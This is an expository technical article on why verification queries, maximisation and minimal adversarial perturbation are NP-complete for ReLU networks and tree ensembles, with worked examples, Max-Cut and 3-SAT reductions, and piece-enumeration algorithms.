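# The computational difficulty of verifying and optimising ReLU networks and tree ensembles

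## ReLU networks, tree ensembles and the questions asked of them

ReLU networks and tree ensembles are two common kinds of machine-learning model that turn a list of numbers into a score. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, adds up the outputs of several decision trees, each of which compares single inputs with thresholds. Both models divide the space of inputs into regions. Within each region, a network's score is a linear function of the input and an ensemble's score is constant. Even after training has fixed the weights, thresholds and leaf values, it is hard to prove a fact about the model that covers infinitely many inputs, or to find the input among them that gives the best score.

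Testing cannot prove that a property holds for every possible input, because each test covers only one. For neural networks, a standard example is airborne collision avoidance, where one wrong output in a rare encounter could kill people. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, checked four properties on each of 45 networks from such a system. Tree ensembles are often used on tabular data about people. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, describe them as practitioners' preferred choice for tabular data, and use the example of an ensemble that scores loan applicants by income, race and age. A lender may want proof that changing only an applicant's recorded race would never change the decision.

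### The two models by formula

Let d be the number of inputs. A ReLU network with ℓ layers starts from the input vector h₀ = x and computes one hidden layer after another:

hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, ℓ−1.

The matrix Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i, the vector bᵢ holds its constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output f(x) is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant, with no maximum taken. The number of layers ℓ includes the output layer, as in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), so the network has ℓ−1 hidden layers. The width w is the number of units in the largest hidden layer.

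Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs and one hidden layer of three units:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

On the input (3, 2) the hidden units output 1, 2 and 0, so f = 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. On (−4, −2) they output 0, 0 and 2, so f = 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. f always equals the larger of the two inputs, because the last two terms add up to x₂ and the first adds x₁ − x₂ if that difference is positive and 0 otherwise.

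A tree ensemble has K trees with at most m leaves each. At every inner node a tree compares one input with a threshold and sends x left if the input is at most the threshold, right otherwise, until x reaches a leaf that carries a number. The ensemble's output is the sum

f(x) = Σₖ Tₖ(x), k = 1, …, K,

where Tₖ(x) is the number on the leaf that x reaches in tree k. Here is an ensemble of two trees on two inputs:

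- Tree 1 returns 3 if x₁ > 2, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 returns 2 if x₁ ≤ 1. If x₁ > 1 it looks at x₂ as well, and returns −1 for x₂ ≤ 1 and 1 for x₂ > 1.

On (3, 2) the output is 3 + 1 = 4, and on (−4, −2) it is 0 + 2 = 2.

A classifier turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off. In the loan example of Zhao and colleagues, an applicant with income 500, race category 1 and age 40 reaches leaves worth 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The logistic function converts their sum, 2.27, into a confidence of about 0.91. The model approves the loan when the confidence exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when the sum exceeds 0. Random forests average the trees' outputs instead of adding them, but for what follows this changes only the scale.

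### Polyhedra and boxes

A hidden unit is active on an input if its z is above 0. The activation pattern of an input is the set of units active on it. Once the pattern is fixed, every maximum in the network disappears, because each active unit outputs z and each inactive unit outputs 0. The first hidden layer is then linear in x, so the weighted sums entering the second layer are too, and so on up to the output. The inputs that share a pattern are those satisfying one linear inequality per hidden unit (z > 0 or z ≤ 0), so they form a polyhedron. These polyhedra are the pieces of the network, and the network computes a single linear function on each.

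In the small network above, the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 0 cut the plane into four pieces. The function f equals x₁ below the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and x₂ above it, on both sides of the line x₂ = 0. Neighbouring pieces can therefore have the same function, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) also notes for networks in general. The two functions agree on the diagonal. A ReLU network is continuous because max(0, z) is continuous at z = 0.

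The diagonal also shows that a face of a piece can lie at any angle. With more layers, the boundaries also bend. In an example from *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020), two first-layer units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), and a second-layer unit is active when their sum exceeds 1. Where both first-layer units are active, this condition is 2x₁ > 1. Where only one is active, it is x₁ − x₂ > 1 or x₁ + x₂ > 1, depending on which. The second-layer unit's boundary is therefore a vertical segment with a slanted ray at each end. Three units could have eight activation patterns, but only seven occur here because the second-layer unit cannot be active when both first-layer units output 0.

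Trees make simpler shapes. Every comparison on the way down a tree narrows the range of a single input, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For the whole ensemble, choose one leaf from every tree. Such a choice is a leaf tuple, and it is valid if some input reaches all the chosen leaves, that is, if their boxes overlap. The overlap of boxes is again a box. Zhao and colleagues prove what one would expect: the boxes of the leaf tuples cover the input space without overlapping, and the output is constant on each. The two-tree example has 2 × 3 = 6 leaf tuples. One of them is invalid, because it would need x₁ > 2 and x₁ ≤ 1 together. The other five give these outputs (the top row is a single box):

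| | x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 < x₁ ≤ 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ > 2 | 2 | 4 |

Between boxes the output jumps. At x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.001 doubles the score from 2 to 4.

A tree ensemble's output is constant within each box, so adding K leaf values is enough to find it. A ReLU network's output can vary within each polyhedron, so finding the best point requires solving a linear program (LP), which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities. Both computations are fast, but a model can have an astronomical number of these pieces. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰⁰ leaf tuples. Most may be invalid, but one can't tell which directly from the list of trees.

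### Three tasks

A **verification query** is the question of whether any input in a set S violates a given condition on the output of a trained model f. S is usually a box or a polyhedron, and the condition is usually one or more linear inequalities such as f(x) ≤ t. The answer "yes" means that the model is unsafe, and "no" means that it is safe. This can be confusing, because people speak of verifying that a property holds, while the formal question is whether some input breaks it. For example, if S is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a network that computes the larger input is safe for the condition f(x) ≤ 1 but unsafe for f(x) ≤ 0.9, which the input (1, 0) violates.

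**Minimal adversarial perturbation.** Given an input x, what is the smallest change δ that alters the model's decision? Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the change by its largest entry (the ℓ∞ norm), so that changing every input by 0.1 counts as a change of 0.1. Write r\* for the size of the smallest change. Suppose that both example models accept an input when the score is above 0, and take the input (3, 2), which both accept. The ensemble rejects only in the box with output −1, whose nearest point is (2, 1), so r\* = 1. The network rejects only when neither input is above 0, so r\* = 3. (Strictly, r\* is the limit of the changes that work, since a box need not contain its own edge.)

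The **maximisation problem** is to find an input in S at which f(x) is largest. For the two-tree ensemble, any input with x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 1 is a solution, and the output there is 4. Picking the best leaf in each tree separately would give 3 + 2 = 5, but those leaves form the invalid leaf tuple, so no input reaches both. Because the trees share the same inputs, we cannot in general solve the problem by maximising each of the K trees separately. An ensemble always attains its maximum because it has finitely many values, but a network may have no maximum if S is unbounded. For example, the network that computes the larger of two numbers has no maximum over the whole plane.

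A procedure that answers verification queries can also find minimal perturbations. Each query checks whether some input within a radius ε of x gets a different decision. If the answer is "yes" for some radius, it is "yes" for every larger one, so binary search can locate the turning point r\*. The search starts with a radius R at which the decision is known to change, tests R/2, keeps the half of the interval that contains r\*, and repeats. Twenty queries shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. For an ensemble, the search can find r\* exactly, because r\* always equals the distance from some coordinate of x to some threshold in a tree. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each contain at most 6,300 thresholds, so 13 queries at radii between neighbouring candidates are enough to identify r\*. The two problems are therefore about equally hard, as Chen and colleagues observe.

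A threshold on the output turns maximisation into a yes-or-no query. Some input in S has f(x) > t exactly when the maximum of f over S is above t, so computing the maximum answers the query, and a method that answers the query for every t can approximate the maximum by binary search. A condition made of several linear inequalities takes one maximisation for each. This also covers models with several outputs, since a weighted sum of a network's outputs is again the output of a ReLU network, and a weighted sum of ensembles is again an ensemble.

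A complete verifier answers every verification query correctly if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" but is usually faster. A search for r\* can treat "unknown" as "perhaps unsafe", and the largest radius verified as safe is then a guaranteed lower bound on r\*.

### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. For a trained model, the size is the number of digits needed to write down the model, the set S and the condition. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. Most researchers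 believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that this conjecture is often regarded as the most fundamental in the subject.

A reduction translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, in polynomial time. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if everything in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "this or this or this", built from three true/false variables or their negations. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, one reduces 3-SAT, or another problem known to be NP-hard, to it. Verification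 queries are NP-complete for both ReLU networks and tree ensembles.

That label rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every instance, unless P equals NP. It doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be, or how hard the problem is for a particular trained model. An algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. The one described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but it is still far from polynomial and doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

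Linear programs (LPs) can be solved in polynomial time. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, which makes the problem NP-hard. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can select which of two sets of inequalities applies. Such variables can encode whether a ReLU unit is active and whether an input goes left or right at a tree node, so verification queries for both models can be written as MILPs.

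### Evidence for "unsafe" and evidence for "safe"

A single violating input proves that a model is unsafe, since anyone can run the model on it and check the output. If a violating input exists, there is one short enough to serve as a certificate. This is because any violation lies in some piece, where it satisfies a system of linear inequalities, and a solvable system of this kind has a rational solution of polynomial length. For an ensemble, the leaf tuple is an equally good certificate. If S is a box, checking it means intersecting K + 1 intervals for each of the d inputs and adding K numbers. The verification query is therefore in NP.

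The annual competition for network verifiers relies on the same fact, because its organisers mostly do not know the right answers in advance. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Rounding complicates this check, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers calculate with finitely many digits. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly. If the computed output missed the claimed violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark a rival's "safe" answer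 as wrong.

Calling a model "safe" is a claim about every input in S, so no single input can establish it, but sometimes a short argument can. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ask whether a toy network can output −1 or less on a certain square. It cannot, because its output is a sum of ReLU units with positive weights, and ReLU units are never negative. But no known method gives every safe model a short proof, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Since the query is NP-complete, short proofs of all its "no" answers would, through reductions, give short proofs of the "no" answers to every problem in NP. NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers think is false. This argument relies only on NP-completeness, so it applies to tree ensembles as well as networks.

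A verifier can instead produce a proof, which may be very long. For networks, the proof is usually a tree of cases. The verifier picks a hidden unit, separates the inputs that activate it from those that do not, and then splits each case on another unit, until the linear inequalities along each branch contradict one another. A list of multipliers certifies each contradiction, because multiplying the inequalities by them and adding the results gives a false statement such as 0 ≤ −2. Each leaf is easy to check, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. In the collision-avoidance experiment of 2022, the verifier found 113 of the 180 queries safe, and the proofs for those 113 had over 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. The 2025 work on proof minimisation removes steps that a proof does not need, and its best algorithm made proofs 37 to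 82 per cent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark.

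## Why both problems are NP-complete

To prove that verification queries are NP-complete, we must show that they are in NP and that they are NP-hard. For membership in NP, a piece can serve as the certificate, given as an activation pattern for a network or a leaf tuple for an ensemble. For hardness, the graph problem Max-Cut reduces to verification queries for both models by nearly the same construction.

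### Membership in NP: guess a piece

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove membership for networks by guessing which hidden units are active. The certificate is one bit per hidden unit. To check it, one writes a linear program with a variable for every input and a variable h for the output of every hidden unit. A unit with weighted sum z contributes these constraints:

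- z ≥ 0 and h = z if its bit is 1;
- z ≤ 0 and h = 0 if its bit is 0.

The inequalities that define S and the one that expresses the violation, say f(x) > t, complete the program. Its size grows only linearly with the size of the query, so an LP algorithm decides in polynomial time whether it has a solution. Any solution contains an input in S that really does violate the condition, because the constraints force every h to equal max(0, z). In the other direction, if some input violates the condition, running the network on it shows which bits to guess. (If z = 0, either bit will do, since h is 0 both ways.)

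Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so the standard approach is to replace f(x) > t with f(x) ≥ t + s, where s ≤ 1, and maximise s. The violation exists under the guessed pattern exactly when the largest s is positive.

For example, we can ask whether Bollig's three-unit network, which computes the larger of two inputs, can output more than 0.9 on the unit square. If we guess the bits 1, 1, 0, the constraints become x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and the output becomes x₁. The largest s is 0.1, at x₁ = 1, so the answer is "yes". The bits 0, 0, 1 leave only the point (0, 0), where the output is 0 and s is −0.9. This guess doesn't show that the output can exceed 0.9, but membership in NP requires only that some guess works when the answer is "yes".

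For an ensemble, the certificate is a leaf tuple. We can check it by intersecting boxes when S is a box, as described earlier, or by solving a linear program when S is a general polyhedron. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two of K boxes overlap, then all K have a point in common. In the case of intervals on a line, every other interval overlaps the one whose left end is furthest to the right, and so extends past that left end. The points just to the right of that end therefore lie in all the intervals. For boxes, the same argument applies to each input separately. So whenever a leaf tuple is invalid, two of its leaves have boxes that do not overlap.

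General polyhedra, by contrast, can intersect in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, any two of the conditions x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 are compatible, but no point meets all three. An activation pattern can be impossible for the same reason, so checking its inequalities in pairs is not enough.

### The missing bound on the input's length

The first published proof for networks, in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), used a simpler certificate. It guesses a violating input, runs the network on it and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this leaves out a step. A certificate must have polynomial length, but the inputs are real numbers, and the proof does not rule out that every violating input needs an enormous or even infinite number of digits. This does happen with other kinds of condition, such as x² = 2, whose only solutions are irrational.

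The bound holds because some violating input is a short solution to the linear inequalities of its piece. Sälzer and Lange added this argument in the journal version of their work, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the bound to a network that receives its own output as its next input, up to T times. The solution's length is also polynomial in T, because T rounds are equivalent to one network with T times as many layers.

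The original argument for tree ensembles, in Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), is that computing f(x) takes time at most proportional to the size of the model, so the problem is in NP. This argument doesn't bound the length of x either, but for trees a short x is easy to construct. Inside the box of a valid leaf tuple, each input can be set to the right end of its interval, which is a threshold of the model or an endpoint of S and is therefore no longer than the query. If the interval has no right end, the left end plus 1 works, and if it has neither, 0 works.

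### Max-Cut as a network

Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible cross from one group to the other. Deciding whether the maximum number of crossing edges, M, is at least a given number c is a classic NP-complete problem. A triangle has M = 2. Two of its nodes must share a group, so the edge between them does not cross, but putting the third node in the other group makes the other two edges cross.

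Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact encoding. The network has one input xᵢ for each node i, and S is the unit box, where every input lies between 0 and 1. Every edge {i, j} becomes two hidden units:

f(x) = Σ [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with the sum running over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, read the inputs as a split of the nodes. Each crossing edge then adds 1 and every other edge adds 0, so f counts the crossing edges.

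The inputs can also be fractions such as 0.3, so we must show that these can't give an output above M. If all inputs except xᵢ are fixed, f is a sum of V-shaped functions |xᵢ − xⱼ| plus a constant, so it is convex in xᵢ. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of the ends, so moving xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher output, never lowers f. Repeating this for each input gives a point with only zeros and ones, where f is the size of a cut. Hence the maximum of f over the unit box is exactly M.

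The verification query "is there an input in the unit box with f(x) > c − ½?" has the answer "yes" exactly when M ≥ c. Writing down the network takes polynomial time, so the query is NP-hard.

For the triangle, f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ − x₃| + |x₂ − x₃|, which is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. Its maximum over the unit box is therefore 2. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), f = 1.4. Moving x₁ to 0 raises f to 1.8, while moving it to 1 would lower f to 1. With x₁ at 0, moving x₂ to 1 raises f to 2, and x₃ can then move to 0 or 1 without changing f. Moving x₃ to 1 gives (0, 1, 1), which separates node 1 from the other two.

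The rule for each step matters more than the order of the steps. Rounding every input to the nearest whole number can lower the output. For example, the network outputs 0.8 at (0, 0.4, 0.4), but rounding gives (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

### Max-Cut as an ensemble

For the ensemble, every edge {i, j} becomes a tree with four leaves. The tree compares xᵢ with ½ and then, on either branch, xⱼ with ½. It returns 1 if the two inputs lie on different sides of ½, and 0 otherwise. The trees' outputs therefore sum to the number of edges between the nodes with xᵢ ≤ ½ and the nodes with xᵢ > ½.

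Rounding is even easier to justify here, because replacing each input by 0 if it is at most ½ and by 1 otherwise doesn't change the result of any comparison in any tree, so the output stays the same. The maximum is therefore again M, and the same query with threshold c − ½ decides whether M ≥ c.

The triangle gives three trees and 4³ = 64 leaf tuples. Only eight are valid, one for each way of placing three inputs on the two sides of ½. Two of these put all three inputs on the same side and have output 0, and the other six have output 2. Picking the best leaf in each tree separately would give 3, but every pair of inputs would then have to lie on different sides, which is impossible.

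The two encodings agree wherever all inputs are 0 or 1. In between they can differ in either direction:

| Input | Network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

The network's output is piecewise linear and grows gradually with the distance between the inputs, while the ensemble's is piecewise constant and jumps when an input passes ½. This difference does not affect the hardness proof.

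The other two tasks are hard for the same reason. Maximising f yields M, and Velibor Mišić has also proved that maximisation is hard for tree ensembles. For minimal adversarial perturbations, the starting point is the centre of the box, where every input is ½ and both models output 0, and the decision depends on whether f(x) > t for some positive t. Within distance r of the centre, two inputs can differ by up to 2r, so the network's largest output there is 2rM. The smallest perturbation that changes the decision therefore has size r\* = t/(2M), so computing r\* exactly gives M. In the triangle with t = 1, r\* is ¼. For the ensemble, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any perturbation, however large, changes the decision.

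### Does the hardness come from the box?

A rounder set S does not make the problem easier, even though the best inputs in the network encoding sit at the corners of the unit box. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows this with a reduction from another NP-complete problem, which gives every edge of a graph an integer weight, possibly negative, and asks whether some cut has a positive total weight. The network multiplies each |xᵢ − xⱼ| by the weight of the edge, and the query is whether the output is positive for some input, with no box restricting the inputs.

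The convexity argument fails when weights can be negative, so fractional values must be turned into a cut another way. For any number θ, putting the nodes with xᵢ > θ in one group and the rest in the other gives a cut. The edge {i, j} crosses this cut exactly when θ lies between xᵢ and xⱼ, a range of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so f(x) is the integral of the cut's weight over all θ. If f(x) is positive, at least one θ must give a cut of positive weight. Froese and colleagues phrase this step differently, writing x as a combination of vectors that each represent one cut.

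This network has no constants, so multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and a tiny ball around the origin is as hard a set as the whole space. Shifting the network moves the ball elsewhere. The resulting theorem covers every family of input sets that contain a ball, possibly of lower dimension, provided an algorithm can find the ball's centre and the directions it spans in polynomial time. That includes round balls as well as boxes and most other polyhedra. (The theorem speaks of coNP-hardness because it asks whether the network is safe, so "yes" and "no" trade places.)

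### The original proofs from 3-SAT

The first hardness proofs for both models started from 3-SAT instead of Max-Cut. A 3-SAT formula has n variables and p conditions, called clauses. Each clause contains three literals, and each literal is a variable or its negation.

Katz and colleagues use one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. For each clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ the network computes

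y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

When the inputs are 0 or 1, y is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The ReLU caps y at 1 when two or three literals are true. The network then adds the values of y for all the clauses, and the sum equals p exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

This fails with fractional inputs. For example, a formula can contain all eight clauses that use each of three variables once, either negated or not. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula has no solution. But if all three inputs are ½, every literal is ½, every clause sums to 1½, and every y equals 1. The network then outputs 8, as if the formula had a solution.

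Katz and colleagues saw the danger and added a second part to the network, which was meant to keep each input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. It computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that this holds only for x near 0 or near 1. As Sälzer and Lange noticed, it holds for every x between 0 and 1 as long as ε is at most ½. In the middle of the range both terms are 0, which the query permits. The input (½, ½, ½) therefore still passes, and the reduction gives the wrong answer on the eight-clause formula. Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty part by

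max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require it to be exactly 0. This expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the reduction now works.

An independent proof by Ruan and colleagues had a similar fault. It treated every negative number as "false", but adding the same number to two negative numbers can give results with different signs. Adding 2 to −3 gives −1, for example, while adding 2 to −1 gives 1. Sälzer and Lange report that the journal version of Katz and colleagues' paper, *Reluplex* (2022), repairs the reduction in a different way but leaves the gap in the membership argument. These errors in the proofs never put the theorem in doubt, and correct proofs of both halves are now available.

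Real-valued inputs cause no such trouble for trees, because a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold an input lies. Kantchelian and colleagues turn each of the formula's p clauses into a tree that compares the clause's three variables with 0.5. The leaf reached when all three literals are false has value −p, and the other leaves have value 1. The ensemble's output f(x), the sum of the trees' values, is p if the assignment satisfies every clause and at most −p + (p − 1) = −1 otherwise. So the formula has a solution exactly when some input has f(x) > 0. Since the question is whether such an input exists anywhere, the result holds however the size of a perturbation is measured. Kantchelian and colleagues add that ensembles produced by ordinary training may still be easy in practice, and they attack them with a mixed-integer program.

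### How simple a hard network can be

Sälzer and Lange also looked for restrictions on the network that would make the query easy, and mostly found that it stays NP-hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough. Their construction for this case folds the whole reduction into a single sum:

f(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where the first sum runs over the n variables, with two hidden units each, and the second over the p clauses, with one unit each. On the unit box the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and for inputs of 0 and 1 it is 0 only if every clause holds. So f can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The eight-clause formula needs 14 hidden units and would have to reach 1.5. At every corner of the box exactly one clause fails, and the output is only 0.5.

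Restricting the weights doesn't make the query much easier either. For any positive rational numbers c and d, it remains NP-hard even if every weight and constant is −c, 0 or d. If the condition on the inputs may be any set of linear inequalities, rather than only bounds on single inputs, it remains NP-hard with only the values −c and c. The networks used to show this have more layers than the Max-Cut network, and some of their hidden units pass z on unchanged. The Max-Cut network has no such units. It has one hidden layer, no constants and only the weights −1, 0 and 1, and each hidden unit takes only two inputs.

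Part of the difficulty can come from the condition on the output. If units that pass z on unchanged are available, the query is NP-hard even when every ReLU unit has at most one non-zero incoming weight. In Sälzer and Lange's construction, each ReLU takes a single variable as input and is used only to force that variable to 0 or 1. Each clause has its own output, and the query is whether all these outputs can be at least 1 at the same time. If such a network had only one hidden layer, a single output and a box for S, the query would be easy, because the output would be a sum of functions of one input each and one could maximise each function separately.

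A trained network usually contains positive, negative and zero weights, but this doesn't make it one of the hard cases. The theorems show that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can rely only on the network being shallow or its weights coming from a small set.

### One tree is easy

A single decision tree poses no such difficulty, however large it is. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the minimal adversarial perturbation exactly by computing the box of every leaf:

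1. Give the root a box that contains all inputs, with every interval running from −∞ to ∞.
2. At a node that compares input xₜ with a threshold η, copy the box to both children and change only the interval for xₜ. The left child's interval ends at η if it previously ended later. The right child's interval begins at η if it previously began earlier.
3. At each leaf whose decision differs from the decision on x, measure the distance from x to the leaf's box. An input inside its interval needs no change, and an input outside must move to the nearer end. The largest of these moves is the distance in the ℓ∞ norm.
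4. Return the smallest distance found.

The second example tree from before returns 2 if x₁ ≤ 1. Otherwise, it returns −1 if x₂ ≤ 1 and 1 if x₂ > 1. On the input (3, 2) it returns 1, which counts as "accept". Only the leaf with value −1 rejects. Its box is x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so x₁ can stay at 3 but x₂ must fall from 2 to 1, which gives r\* = 1.

Storing d intervals for every leaf takes time proportional to d times the number of nodes. A small change removes the factor d. The algorithm walks through the tree depth-first with a single box, and restores the old interval whenever it backs out of a branch. It also carries along the distance from x to the current box. A comparison narrows one interval, so the new distance is the larger of the old distance and the move that this one input now needs. Each node then takes a constant amount of work, and the total time is linear in the size of the tree.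 (The best distance so far has to start at infinity. The published pseudocode sets it to 0, an evident slip, since no later distance could then replace it.)

The same leaf boxes can be used to verify a condition on a box S or to maximise the output over S. For either task, one intersects each leaf's box with S and checks the values on the leaves whose boxes overlap S.

### Where the difficulty enters

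For ensembles, the hardness comes from adding trees together. Each tree in the Max-Cut ensemble has only four leaves, and making a single tree return 1 is easy. But the trees share inputs, so a choice that makes one edge's tree return 1 can prevent another's from doing so.

Merging the ensemble into a single tree would remove the sum and let us use the linear-time algorithm, but the merged tree can be exponentially larger than the ensemble. Merging means hanging a copy of the second tree under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of the result, and so on, and dropping the branches that no input can reach. For a graph of n nodes, each with at least one edge, the merged tree has 2ⁿ leaves, one for each way of placing n inputs on the two sides of ½. That is eight leaves for the triangle but about 10³⁰ for a graph with 100 nodes, even if the original ensemble has only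 a few hundred trees of four leaves.

For networks, adding units in one hidden layer has the same effect. Without ReLUs, the network is a single linear function and the query is a single linear program. With u ReLU units, the query can be solved by trying all 2ᵘ activation patterns and solving a linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the query takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. Ten units, for example, require at most 1,024 linear programs, whatever the number of inputs. The number of programs grows exponentially when u grows with the problem, as it does in the Max-Cut network, which has two units per edge. One hidden layer is enough to make the query hard, because its output is already a weighted sum of terms that share their inputs, like an ensemble's.

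The two models differ in what their size measures. A tree has one leaf for each piece, so one traversal of the tree answers the query. A network can have exponentially more pieces than units. For example, a single hidden layer of n units, each comparing a different input with ½, divides the input space into 2ⁿ pieces.

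## Searching piece by piece: few inputs or few trees

A hidden layer can have 2ⁿ pieces when each of its n units depends on a different input. If the model has only a few inputs, the boundaries cut a low-dimensional space into far fewer pieces. Checking every piece can then be practical, and it answers a verification query or finds the maximum exactly. This takes polynomial time for tree ensembles and fixed-depth networks when the number of inputs is fixed. For ensembles, it also takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed, however many inputs there are.

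### Leaf tuples as cliques

Chen and colleagues turn the search for valid leaf tuples into a graph problem. They take S to be a box, make a node for every leaf whose box overlaps S, and join two leaves by an edge if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the graph is K-partite, meaning that its nodes fall into K groups with no edges inside a group. A clique, which is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge, therefore has at most one leaf from each tree, and the cliques with K nodes are exactly the valid leaf tuples. S contains an input with f(x) > t if and only if the leaf values of some K-clique add up to more than t.

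Checking the leaves in pairs is enough because, as shown earlier, if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point. Geometers describe this property by saying that boxes have Helly number two (Bhore, Suri and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Optimal Dynamic Data Structures for Maximum Depth and Klee's Measure of Boxes*). Half-planes lack this property, so a graph built in the same way from the states of a network's hidden units could contain a clique for an activation pattern that no input produces.

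To find the K-cliques, Chen and colleagues merge the trees one at a time. They compare every leaf of the first tree with every leaf of the second and store the common box of each overlapping pair as a new node. They then compare these nodes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. In the two-tree example, five of the six pairs overlap. Suppose a third tree returns 5 if x₂ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise. Two of the five boxes require x₂ > 1, so they overlap only one of its leaves, while the other three overlap both. This gives eight valid leaf tuples out of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The largest sum among them is 7, although the largest leaf values of the three trees add up to 10.

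The leaves of each tree cover the whole input space, so every stored box overlaps at least one leaf of the next tree, and the number of boxes never falls from one round of merging to the next. If V leaf tuples are valid at the end, each round therefore compares at most V boxes with m leaves. Each comparison involves d intervals, so the total work is at most about K·m·d·V steps.

There are two ways to bound V. Choosing one of m leaves in each of K trees gives V ≤ mᴷ. The other bound comes from the thresholds. A tree with m leaves makes m − 1 comparisons, so the ensemble has at most K(m − 1) thresholds. If tⱼ of them concern input j, they divide its range into tⱼ + 1 intervals, and the intervals for all the inputs form a grid of (t₁ + 1)(t₂ + 1)⋯(t_d + 1) cells. All points in a cell reach the same leaves, so V is at most the number of cells. That number is largest when the thresholds are spread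 evenly over the inputs, which gives

V ≤ (K(m − 1)/d + 1)ᵈ.

Chen and colleagues instead use a general theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which gives a bound with the same exponent but a larger base. They state the running time as min{O(mᴷ), O((2Km)ᵈ)}.

For an ensemble of 100 trees with 64 leaves each, the grid has at most this many cells:

| Inputs | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,301 |
| 2 | 9,928,801 |
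| 4 | about 6 × 10¹² |
| 10 | about 10²⁸ |

The bound mᴷ is about 10¹⁸⁰ for this ensemble, so it is useful only when there are very few trees. Three such trees have at most 262,144 leaf tuples, regardless of the number of inputs. Ensembles in practice usually have too many trees and too many inputs to list every tuple. In that case, Chen and colleagues stop merging early and settle for a bound on the output.

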